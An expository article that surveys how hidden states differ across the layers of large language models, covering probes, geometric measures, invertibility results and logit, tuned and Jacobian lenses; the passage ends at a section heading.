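# Differences in abstraction between the layers of large language models, and whether late-layer states can be read out or reused as input

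## How information moves through a language model's layers, and three meanings of mismatch

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a single character. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers rewrites that vector until the model can predict the next token from it. The vector stays the same length throughout, but its contents change. In the early layers it mostly encodes which token stands at that position. In the middle layers it holds more abstract content, such as which sense of a word the context supports, and in the late layers it encodes a prediction.

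This raises the questions of whether people can find out what information a vector from the middle or top of the stack carries, and whether such a vector can go back in at the bottom, where the early layers would process it like an ordinary token's vector. Both questions matter for proposals to let models reason in vectors instead of written words, and for anyone who would have to check that reasoning.

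### One token's path through the model

A language model learns one vector, called an input embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To process the token "Barack", it first looks up that token's embedding. This embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The value of the residual stream after a given layer is the position's hidden state at that layer.

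Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward sublayer then transforms each position on its own. In the usual design, the pre-norm transformer, both follow the same rule:

h(l+1) = h(l) + SubLayer(Norm(h(l)))

The term h(l) is the stream before sublayer l. Norm makes a copy of it at a standard size. In layer normalization, it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The sublayer works on this copy, and the model adds the result to the original stream. Attention also uses the normalized states of earlier positions, which the short formula leaves out. The first transformers instead normalized the sum after each addition. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On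 Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that normalizing the sublayer's input instead keeps the training signal stable at the start of training, so developers can drop the slow warm-up phase that the older design needs.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, here probably "Obama". Then it looks up the input embedding of "Obama", which enters the first layer at the next position, and the process repeats.

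A language model's last step, the unembedding, has a different job from its first, the embedding, and does not undo it, despite its name. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a model that has no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. The best such a model can do is predict which token tends to follow the current one, so it should map "Barack" to "Obama" and not back to "Barack".

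*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) notes that most current decoders never normalize the stream itself, so its length (norm) grows with depth. Geometry explains much of this growth. If each update is at a right angle to the stream, the squared lengths add, so a hundred updates of length 1 on top of an embedding of length 1 give a vector of length about 10. If all the updates point the same way as the stream, the length reaches 101. Only updates that consistently point against the stream would keep the length from growing, and Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, consider that unlikely in a space of so many dimensions.

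Most measurements show that residual stream norms grow with depth. An early LessWrong post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, or roughly fivefold in total, though norms decreased at some layers in some other models. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, describe growth that often spans several orders of magnitude from the embeddings to the final layers.

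Some recent models don't simply add each layer's output to a single residual stream. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explanations of model architectures, DeepSeek V4 keeps four parallel residual streams for each token and mixes them at every sublayer. Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes this scheme, in which each layer takes a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs. The weights depend on learned parameters, whereas the pre-norm rule gives every earlier output the same weight. Both designs change how a layer gets its input from earlier layers, but neither sends anything from a late layer back to an early one.

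### Why a late result cannot reach the early layers directly

Within one pass, information moves upward through the layers and forward through the text. Attention lets a new position draw on every earlier position, but only at matching depth. Each position makes its content available to later ones through two vectors, a key and a value, which a standard layer computes from the output of the layer below (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026, *The Recurrent Transformer*). Layer 5 at a new position can therefore use what layer 4 computed about an earlier token, but not what layer 20 computed about it, even though the model may have finished that computation several tokens ago. No attention sublayer ever receives the last layer's output, so its only effect is on the choice of the next token.

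*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. It draws on experiments by Lepori and colleagues, who found that a model's state for "bank" is ambiguous in the shallow layers and settles on the river bank only in deeper ones. Suppose it settles in the sixth block of layers. When the model processes a later question about whether the man will find an ATM there, blocks one to five can use only the ambiguous state, so they can begin treating the bank as a financial one before the correct reading is available. One 2025 model answered that an ATM was highly likely, right after giving advice about footwear for a river bank. Newer models make this error much less often, but information still takes the same route through their layers.

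A result computed in a late layer can return to the first layer only as a token. If the model writes "river bank", the embeddings of those words enter the first layer, and every layer can use them. This is part of why a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, helps so much.

A token can carry much less information than the hidden state that produced it, though. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one token carries at most 16 bits. The hidden state in the smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 numbers. That comparison overstates the loss, since a state need not use its full capacity and later positions can still reach most of its content at higher layers. But a single token cannot show that two continuations were almost equally likely, or what else the model had computed. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better,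 Researchers Sidestep Language* cites this loss and the computation needed to convert between vectors and words as reasons researchers want to skip the conversion.

The other reason is serial computation, meaning steps that each need the result of the step before. When a model tracks a changing situation, the state after each event depends on the state before it. In a transformer, the updated state has to sit at least one layer higher than the old one, so after enough events the model runs out of layers. Mozer and colleagues note, however, that for some problems of this type the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, because the model can combine the updates in a tree instead of a chain. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

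Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify the limit. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations a model can carry out between two points where a human could read an intermediate result. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest in Google's Gemma 3 family, they calculate an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Nearly all of this depth comes from the layers, and longer text adds almost nothing. If the model instead fed its last hidden state back as the next input (a continuous thought), and nobody could interpret that vector, the chain would continue from one pass into the next. The added depth appeals to people who want stronger reasoning, but it worries people who rely on the written chain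 of thought to see what a model is doing.

### An early proposal: the Feedback Transformer

The wish for a downward path is not new. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, changed what attention looks at. In their Feedback Transformer, the model finishes all layers at a position and then merges the states of every layer, embedding included, into one memory vector:

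m(t) = Σ softmax(w)ₗ · x(t, l)

The vector x(t, l) is the state at position t after layer l, and the weights w are learned numbers, one per layer. At all later positions, every layer attends to these memory vectors instead of the states at its own depth. Even the first layer at a new position can therefore use the most abstract results from earlier positions.

The difference was large on tasks that require tracking a state. Given a list of moves on a small grid, a standard transformer gave the correct final position 68% of the time and the Feedback Transformer 100%. On short programs with three variables, the scores were 33.7% and 99.1%, and increasing the standard model's layers from four to eight raised its score to only 47.4%. The gain on ordinary text was smaller. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a feedback model with 126 million parameters reached a perplexity of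 18.3 (lower is better), against 19.9 for a standard model with 140 million.

To test part of their design, Fan and colleagues built the memory from a single layer instead of a mixture of layers. Higher layers worked better. A memory made from the top layer alone performed almost as well as the full design, while one made from the first layer did no better than a standard transformer. So lower layers can make good use of top-layer states, at least through attention and in a small model trained this way from the beginning. The experiment doesn't show what the lower layers of an ordinary model would do with such states, which they have never received.

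Feedback made training slower. A standard transformer processes all positions of a training text in parallel, because no layer depends on a higher one. With feedback, the model cannot start processing position 2 until position 1 has gone through every layer. Training on WikiText-103 took 3.5 days instead of 1.2, even after Fan and colleagues had simplified the attention computation to save time.

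Researchers are still working on more cautious versions of the idea. Oncescu and colleagues let each layer attend to its own earlier outputs instead of the top layer's. This no longer sends top-layer states down to the lower layers, but it makes efficient training easier. Their 6-layer model with 300 million parameters reached a lower prediction error than a standard 24-layer transformer. Looped transformers instead apply the same block of layers several times before producing a token.

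### Scale, coordinates and content

The claim that a late state does not "match" the early layers' usual input can mean different things, and the remedy depends on the meaning. Two-entry vectors are enough to show the difference.

A scale mismatch is a difference in size. For example, an ordinary embedding of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and a late state of (30, 40) has length 50, but both point in the same direction. A pre-norm model normalizes both to the same size before the first sublayer, so that sublayer receives the same input in either case. Several works, including *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), note that what a block computes depends far more on the direction of a state than on its scale.

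The problem arises one step later, when the model adds the sublayer's result back to the state. Suppose the sublayer produces the update (−0.8, 0.6) in both cases. Adding it to the embedding gives (−0.2, 1.4), a turn of 45 degrees. Adding it to the late state gives (29.2, 40.6), a turn of about one degree. Figliolia and Millidge describe this effect in general terms, noting that the same update can rotate a small state substantially and leave a large one almost unchanged. The early layers would compute their usual updates, but these would barely change the oversized input. Dividing the late state by 50 before using it as input removes the problem.

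A coordinate mismatch means that two layers store the same information along different directions. Suppose the early layers use the first entry for "is alive" and the second for "is plural", so that "horse" is (1, 0). If a late layer uses the opposite order, "horse" becomes (0, 1), which in the early layers' coordinates describes something plural and lifeless, such as "bricks". Rescaling the entries doesn't fix this, but a fixed matrix that swaps them does so for every word. In a real model, the matrix would be larger and would have to be estimated from data, but it would still be a single linear map.

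With a content mismatch, the late state carries a different kind of information from the embedding. Suppose the first entry encodes which name is at this position, −1 for "Michelle" and 1 for "Barack", and the second encodes how strongly the model predicts "Obama" as the next token. The embeddings are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). By the top layer, in this simplified case, the model has dropped the first name and kept only the prediction, so both states are (0, 1). An early layer that needs the name cannot recover it from this vector, and no matrix can map the same vector to two different embeddings. A map could turn it into the embedding of "Obama", which the early layers can process, but the model already does this when it writes the token. Getting more out of the late state would require retraining the early layers to work with predictions.

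Real states will usually show some of each kind of mismatch. Mismatch in content in particular is a matter of degree, because the residual stream keeps whatever no layer has removed, so a late state may well contain the current word alongside the prediction.

### Two opposed expectations

One can argue from the same architecture that late states should be usable early and that they should not.

The case for reusing late states starts from the residual stream, which all layers share. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise argues that prediction, context and coordination between layers must all be represented as directions in one common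 space. If a direction meant one thing at layer 5 and something else at layer 25, the layers in between would have to do extra work to move information around. On another view, transformers work by iterative refinement, with each layer slightly improving a running guess at the output. If so, a late state is a better version of an early one, and sending it through the layers again might improve it further.

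However, layers that share a space do not necessarily share a code. Elhage and colleagues stress that a layer can send different information to different layers by using separate subspaces. They found that embeddings and unembeddings share some dimensions while each also has dimensions of its own, and they saw hints that some components clear out old information to make room. Srivastava and Kanan examined the learned gains in the normalization step in 16 models. The gains grow with depth and also change direction, so two layers would weight the entries of the same stream differently. This is weaker evidence for separate codes than it may sound, because in LLaMA-2 7B, the model they analyze most closely, about 99% of the dimensions follow one shared trajectory and a few outliers produce the rotation.

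The stronger consideration, to my mind's eye of the architecture, is training.

An ordinary model's early layers have only received token embeddings at the bottom of the stack, so they were never trained to handle anything else. The refinement view doesn't settle whether they could use late-layer states either. Figliolia and Millidge observe that late layers often change the residual stream very little, which fits refinement, but they argue that this may be partly because the stream's norm grows, leaving late updates too small to change its direction much.

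The disagreement is easier to test if we separate reading a state from reusing it. To read states, a researcher can fit a separate tool to each layer, and that tool can correct for any difference of scale or coordinates. In the example of the horse, a small classifier trained on the late layer would easily learn that the second entry means "is alive". It would also find the prediction of "Obama" in the late state, where the early layers would read a name. When a state is reused as input, frozen early layers can't be adjusted to fit it, so it must arrive in a form that their weights can process. A researcher may therefore read a state easily and still get nonsense after feeding it back. The early layers can also respond sensibly to a vector that no available tool can put into words.

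## What probes and geometric measures find in each layer

Researchers usually test whether a hidden state carries a property, such as the sentiment of a text, by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the state. By training a separate probe for each layer, they can see which layers make the property easiest to read. Geometric measures, which need no labels, describe the shape of a set of states, such as how many independent directions it fills, or compare how similar two sets are.

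### Training and checking a probe

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, used probes to find out where language models represent human values such as curiosity, equality and discipline. For each of ten values, GPT-4o wrote 800 short texts, half about the value and half not, and rated every token's relevance from 0 to 6. The researchers ran the texts through an unmodified model and recorded the output of each layer's feed-forward sublayer. For every layer, they then fitted a linear probe:

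score = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the recorded vector, w holds one weight for each of its entries, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. The researchers fitted the probes on 90% of the texts and compared the probes' scores with GPT-4o's ratings on the remaining 10%. In all six models they tested, the correlation between scores and ratings rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell or fluctuated.

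The held-out texts matter because hidden states have so many entries. If a state has 4,096 entries, a linear probe has enough weights to fit almost any labeling of 1,000 training examples, including a random one. Good scores on new texts show that the probe hasn't just memorized its training examples, but it may still be detecting something that correlates with the label. For example, texts about curiosity might be more cheerful than the others. The researchers therefore also applied each probe to the texts about the other nine values, and it scored clearly higher on the texts about its own value.

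A placebo is another useful control. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that represent the causes of jealousy, such as another person's superiority, and used the same method to extract a direction for the day of the week. The day on which a story takes place should have no bearing on jealousy, so if the weekday direction had also seemed to explain it, the method would have been picking up noise.

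A separate probe for each layer can correct for differences in scale and coordinates, so a fall in accuracy with depth suggests a mismatch in content, meaning that the property has become harder to extract with any linear formula. A test for a coordinate mismatch could, for example, train a probe on layer 5 and apply it unchanged to rescaled states from layer 20. If that probe failed but a new one succeeded, layer 20 would still hold the property, but along a different direction. Shou and Guan report that representations become stable in the middle to late layers, which suggests that a probe trained on an early layer would often fail on later ones.

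### The older picture: from the current token to the next

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found that in a language model, states gradually lost information about the current token from layer to layer and gained information about the next token. They estimated the mutual information between a state and a token, meaning how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the token. Nobody can calculate this reliably for raw vectors of 512 numbers, so they sorted five million states per layer, all from the 1,000 most frequent tokens, into 10,000 clusters and measured how much a state's cluster revealed about the token.

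They also trained the same architecture on the same data for two other tasks. A translation model, which needs the exact identity of each word it translates, lost much less information about the current token. A masked language model, which fills in missing words, lost some of this information and then regained it in the top two layers. The loss therefore depends on what the model has to produce, not on depth alone.

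This measurement is coarse, however, because it treats states in the same cluster as identical, even if a small difference between them would reveal the token. The decline shows that token identity is no longer the main factor in how the states are arranged, but the states may still contain that information.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a more abrupt change in larger models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They studied five 32-layer models and represented each 20-token text by the state of its last token. At each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the resulting cloud of points, which is roughly the number of independent features needed to describe a point's position within it.

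The estimate of the dimension d relies on distances between neighboring points. In an evenly filled d-dimensional space, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so enclosing twice as many neighbors requires increasing r by a factor of about 2^(1/d). This factor is 1.41 for a flat sheet but only about 1.035 for a 20-dimensional cloud, so the observed ratios of distances indicate d.

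The intrinsic dimension was on the order of tens throughout, although each state has 4,096 entries. In most of the models, it began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had fallen again by about layer 20. In OPT, it peaked later, between layers 17 and 23. An untrained model had no peak, and the peak grew during training. The dimension stayed low in all layers when the words in the text were shuffled. The peak therefore seems to reflect something the models learned about language rather than a feature of the architecture.

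Around the start of this phase, probes became much less accurate at predicting a sentence's length and at detecting whether a particular word had occurred. Meanwhile, probes for scrambled word order and for words that make no sense in context approached their best accuracy and mostly stayed there up to the last layers. Accuracy at detecting particular words partly recovered after the peak, probably because information about specific words is needed again when the model is about to output a token. Late states therefore carry much of the syntactic and semantic information from the middle layers as well as a prediction.

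Cheng and colleagues also compared each text's nearest neighbors across layers and found that texts that were neighbors during the high-dimensional phase had often been far apart at the bottom of the network. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the whole cloud of points can't explain this, because neither changes any point's nearest neighbors. The neighbors most likely change because the last token's state contains little besides that token at the bottom, and by the middle layers attention has added information from the other 19 tokens.

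### Middle layers against the last layer

If the last layer specializes in predicting the next token, an earlier layer might be a better source of general information about a text. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 tasks that involve classifying, clustering or ranking texts using only their vectors. They scored every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

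The training task may explain which layers give the highest accuracy. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to the final layers in four image transformers that don't predict an image piece by piece. In AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, accuracy peaked in the middle. This fits the older finding that the training task shapes the top layers, although the image models differ in other ways too.

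A more recent comparison suggests that the middle layers have a real but often small advantage. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in a text and trained a linear classifier on the average. They did this for the residual stream and for vectors inside each layer, including the normalized copy of the stream that the feed-forward sublayer takes as input. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for four of the models.

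| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Normalized copy, 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

Across all nine models, moving from the last layer to 60% depth changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points. Using the normalized copy at that depth raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points over the last layer. Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% depth after seeing which depths worked best in these same models, so the gain on a new model may be somewhat smaller.

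A normalized copy of the stream scores higher than the raw stream, although it contains hardly any information that the raw stream lacks. The averaging step is a plausible reason. A few tokens with very long vectors can dominate the average of the raw stream, while normalization gives every token a similar weight. If that is right, some of the apparent difference in content between layers is a difference in scale.

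The two studies used different tasks, which probably explains part of the gap between their results. Clustering and ranking typically use the distances between vectors as they are, while a trained classifier can ignore unhelpful directions and give more weight to useful ones. If a late layer arranges texts by their likely next token, texts on the same topic may end up far apart even though the topic is still easy to extract, which would hurt clustering much more than classification. Last-layer states did only slightly worse than middle-layer ones on Odonnat and colleagues' tasks, so they can't have lost most of the general information about a text.

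### Abstract rules in the middle layers

Sentiment and topic are closely tied to particular words, so a probe that detects them may be responding to vocabulary. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which vocabulary can't reveal the answer. Each sequence followed one of six patterns, such as ABBA ("cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil"). Each input contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third example. The researchers trained a probe to identify the pattern in sequences built from one set of words, then tested it on sequences built from a second set with no words in common. They repeated this with the sets swapped and averaged the results.

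The probe transferred best in the middle layers. A second probe, which had to identify the last visible word, became less accurate at about the same depth. Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about particular words into reusable rules.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported. If a probe works on words that weren't in its training data, the layer must write the pattern along roughly the same directions for the training words and the new ones. The drop in word identity is harder to interpret, because these probes used only the update that a layer adds to the residual stream, not the full hidden state. A layer can add nothing about the current word and still leave in place what earlier layers wrote about it, so the result shows what the middle layers contribute but can't show that the hidden state has lost the word's identity.

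The researchers also compared the two vocabularies with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar each state is to every other state in the same set and then checks whether those similarities match across the two sets. Alignment, too, was highest in the middle layers. This evidence is weaker than the probe's because three of the patterns in the CKA test had three words and the other three had four, so some of the alignment could come from length. The researchers avoided this problem in the probes by using only four-word patterns.

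The same work found that intrinsic dimension dipped in the middle layers, which seems to contradict the peak that Cheng and colleagues found there. But the two teams measured different sets of states. Cheng and colleagues used 10,000 unrelated snippets of text at a time. Zhang, Shen and colleagues used the states that a model passed through while answering 50 school-level math questions, with at most 30 tokens per answer. Many of these states came from the same answer, and all came from the same kind of task.

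Skean and colleagues measured yet another quantity, the spread of the tokens within a single text. They first compute the similarity between every pair of token states and then the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, which show how the total variation is divided among independent directions. With pᵢ as the share of the i-th direction, the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy S is low when a few directions account for most of the variation. In Pythia, it dropped in the middle layers. This is compatible with a peak in Cheng and colleagues' measure, because tokens within a text can become more alike while different texts come to differ in more ways. S can also be affected by scale, because each token counts in proportion to its squared length. A single state 100 times as long as the others would push S close to zero, even if the other tokens were as varied as before. Neither a peak nor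 a dip directly measures how much information a layer holds.

### How much of the input survives

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never lead to the same final hidden state at the last token. In a strict mathematical sense, then, a late state has discarded none of the input, even though the scores for word identity decline.

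Their proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights θ:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The usual building blocks of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so D is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. D isn't zero everywhere, because some weights keep the two prompts apart, for instance by having an attention head copy the first token that differs. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of producing a collision. Gradient descent can't turn a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none, so training doesn't create collisions either. There are finitely many prompts up to any maximum length, so the result holds for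 all of them at once.

The theorem allows for deliberate exceptions, such as giving two tokens the same embedding, and assumes exact arithmetic, which real computers don't provide. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in existing models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs per model, and found no two that were identical. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. The states also get longer with depth, so the late layers don't necessarily separate prompts better relative to that length.

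They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt using the model and the hidden states of all positions at one layer. Starting with the first position, it runs the model on candidate tokens and compares each resulting state with the given one. When they match, it has found the token and moves on to the next position. It uses the gradient of the mismatch to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, in 28 seconds on average. Without the gradient, the same search took more than an hour. Recovering text from the last layer took only slightly longer than from the first.

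SIPIT succeeds because it can test guesses, and even a tiny difference between two states is enough to reject a wrong one. An early layer that receives a late state instead applies a few fixed operations to it, and a difference in the third decimal place will normally have almost no effect on the result. Information can therefore be present in a state, because some procedure could recover it, but not usable, because the next computation can't easily extract it. The theorem concerns only whether information is present, while a linear probe gives a rough indication of whether it is usable.

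In the earlier example of a content mismatch, the late states for "Michelle" and "Barack" were both (0, 1). The theorem implies that real states would almost certainly differ at least slightly, say (−0.001, 1) and (0.001, 1). A matrix that multiplies the first entry by 1,000 could restore the name, but it would amplify any error in that entry by the same factor. Without such a matrix, the early layers would receive the name at a thousandth of its usual strength, next to a strong signal for a prediction.

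### Rebuilding a text from a single state

Recovering a text from a single state is harder than recovering it from the states of all its positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues left the single-state problem open. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a system to do it approximately. An adapter, which is a small neural network, converts the last token's hidden state into several vectors with the format of input embeddings. A second language model receives these vectors with a written instruction and generates a reconstruction of the original text. In the main experiments, the researchers trained only the adapter, using 640,000 snippets from Wikipedia.

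For snippets of 16 tokens, the system recovered about half of the words. The overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.48 for states from Llama-3.1-8B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.64 for Gemma-7B, each at its best layer. The second model could have predicted some words from the usual style of Wikipedia articles. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues trained the system on states paired with unrelated texts. Its performance fell sharply, so most of the recovered content must have come from the state.

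The reconstructions preserved the general meaning better than the details. In one example, the original text introduced a list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film and mentioned 18 films. The reconstruction described the same kind of list, but for the 80th awards and with 14 films. As the text length rose from 8 to 64 tokens, the overlap score fell from about 0.60 to 0.36, while the topic remained comparatively easy to recover.

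Zhao and colleagues also trained separate adapters for six layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Recovery was best around layers 10 to 15 of 32, and the topic was about equally recoverable from layers 10 through 20. This resembles the results for probes. For Gemma-7B, however, the best layer was the 26th, close to the top of the model, so a state isn't necessarily a poor record of the input just because it comes from a late layer.

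Rep2Text also bears on the reuse of states, since the adapter's output is fed into the second model as input. That model can use the output even though its early layers were never trained on hidden states. But this relies heavily on the adapter, which is nonlinear, spreads one state over several input positions, and was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples for a single task. The experiment shows that some of the content can be translated well into the early layers' format, but not what would happen if the state were passed in untranslated.

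### Decodable and used

A probe can find a property in a hidden state whether or not the model relies on that property. To test whether the model does, Zhang, Kang and colleagues took the direction their probe had found for a value and added it to the model's internal vectors while it processed a text. This shifted the model's judgments about concrete events and its choices between two actions, but not its judgments about abstract descriptions of a value, even though the probe could read the value from those descriptions very well.

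The researchers suggest that abstract values act as anchors that are difficult to move, but there are simpler explanations. The model may base its judgments of abstract descriptions on other directions that carry the same information. Or the descriptions may have been so clear that no moderate push could change the answer. The researchers excluded concrete events when the model was already nearly certain about them, but they mention no such filter for the descriptions. The probe's accuracy can't show which explanation is right, because it would be equally high in each case.

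A failed probe also doesn't settle whether the model uses a property. A linear probe misses properties that a layer encodes nonlinearly, which the model's attention and feed-forward sublayers may still be able to use. More powerful probes would detect more of these properties, but they can also work out a property that the state contains only implicitly. Their success is then better evidence of what the probe can compute than of what the model represents.

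A probe's score also can't predict how an early layer would respond to a late layer's state. Suppose a probe detects sarcasm in layer 25 with 95% accuracy. If that layer's state is fed into the first layer, the first layer might respond to the sarcasm, ignore it, or treat the direction that encodes it as part of an unrelated word.

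## Reading hidden states as lists of words

A probe tests for a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. A lens turns a hidden state into a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it can also reveal content that nobody thought to look for. Within a layer, the lens applies the same formula to every input.

### The logit lens

The simplest version, the logit lens, dates from 2020. It treats a state from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and runs the model's output step on it:

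softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the state after layer l, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives the list.

The normalization corrects any scale mismatch. But the formula can't correct a coordinate mismatch, because it decodes the middle layer as if its content were encoded along the same directions as the last layer's. In the earlier example, it would decode the early layer's "horse" as "bricks".

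The assumption is reasonable near the top of the model, because few layers remain that could change the stream, but it fails further down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". In the upper layers, "Mars" and then "red" topped the list. Below 58% of the model's depth, the top entries were fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

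Researchers have still learned a lot from this method. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists several findings, including that predictions form gradually over the layers and that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they produce a word in another language.

### Learned corrections

In 2023, two groups tried to correct the coordinates with matrices fitted to data. Din and colleagues fitted linear maps between layers, so that multiplying an early state by a matrix gives the best available guess at the later state. The tuned lens, by Belrose and colleagues, learns a matrix Aₗ and a constant vector bₗ for each layer:

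softmax(W_U norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output, but an accurate prediction doesn't necessarily reflect what the state contains at that point. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% depth onward, and "Mars" appeared only in some layers, lower in the list. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the early layers, the learned matrix was close to the identity, which leaves a state unchanged, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from bₗ. That vector is the same for every input, so we can't learn anything about a particular state from the better predictions at those depths.

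### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published an alternative in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, calculates its matrix from the model's own derivatives. Suppose one entry of a middle-layer state changes slightly. The later layers pass the change on, and every entry of the final state shifts a little. A Jacobian is the table of all these sensitivities: row i, column j gives the change in the i-th entry of the final state per unit of change in the j-th entry of the middle one. The lens uses an average of such tables:

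Jₗ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)], with t′ ≥ t

The average E runs over positions t, over the same and all later positions t′, and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the change at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the lists noisier. The readout is then

softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

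Averaging across contexts separates the words a state generally makes the model more likely to say from those it promotes in one context. Suppose a state contains the concept of France. Strengthening that concept slightly might raise the score of "Paris" by 2 in a text about capitals, "French" by 2 in a text about languages, and "Europe" by 2 in a text about continents, while raising "France" by 1 in all three. "France" comes second in each context but has the highest average increase, at 1 compared with 0.67 for each of the other words.

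Including later positions also matters. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind whom Anthropic invited to comment, explains why in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it immediately looks up facts such as "basketball", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens based only on the next token would tend to miss it. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

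Nanda also suggests why derivatives work better here than a map fitted by regression. The fitted map predicts the final state, so for a state about basketball it includes whatever later layers usually work out from that topic. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger much of that later processing, so it stays closer to what the state contains now.

The mathematics supports pushing a state along these directions better than it supports reading the state. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that a Jacobian is accurate only for small changes around one point, whereas the readout multiplies the entire state by Jₗ. Ostrow and colleagues add that an average of many Jacobians may resemble none of them. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), one property survives averaging. Each token has its own J-lens vector, a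 row of the matrix W_U Jₗ, and of all small pushes of equal length, a push along that vector raises the token's score the most on average across contexts. This doesn't establish that the token at the top of a list names what the state represents, which has to be tested by experiment.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore built six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the input nor the output, such as Mars in the example above. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost none of the concepts on two sets where the next token was just a period or a line break. However, it was the best of the three at predicting the model's actual next token, and the J-lens was the worst.

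### What the lists contain at different depths

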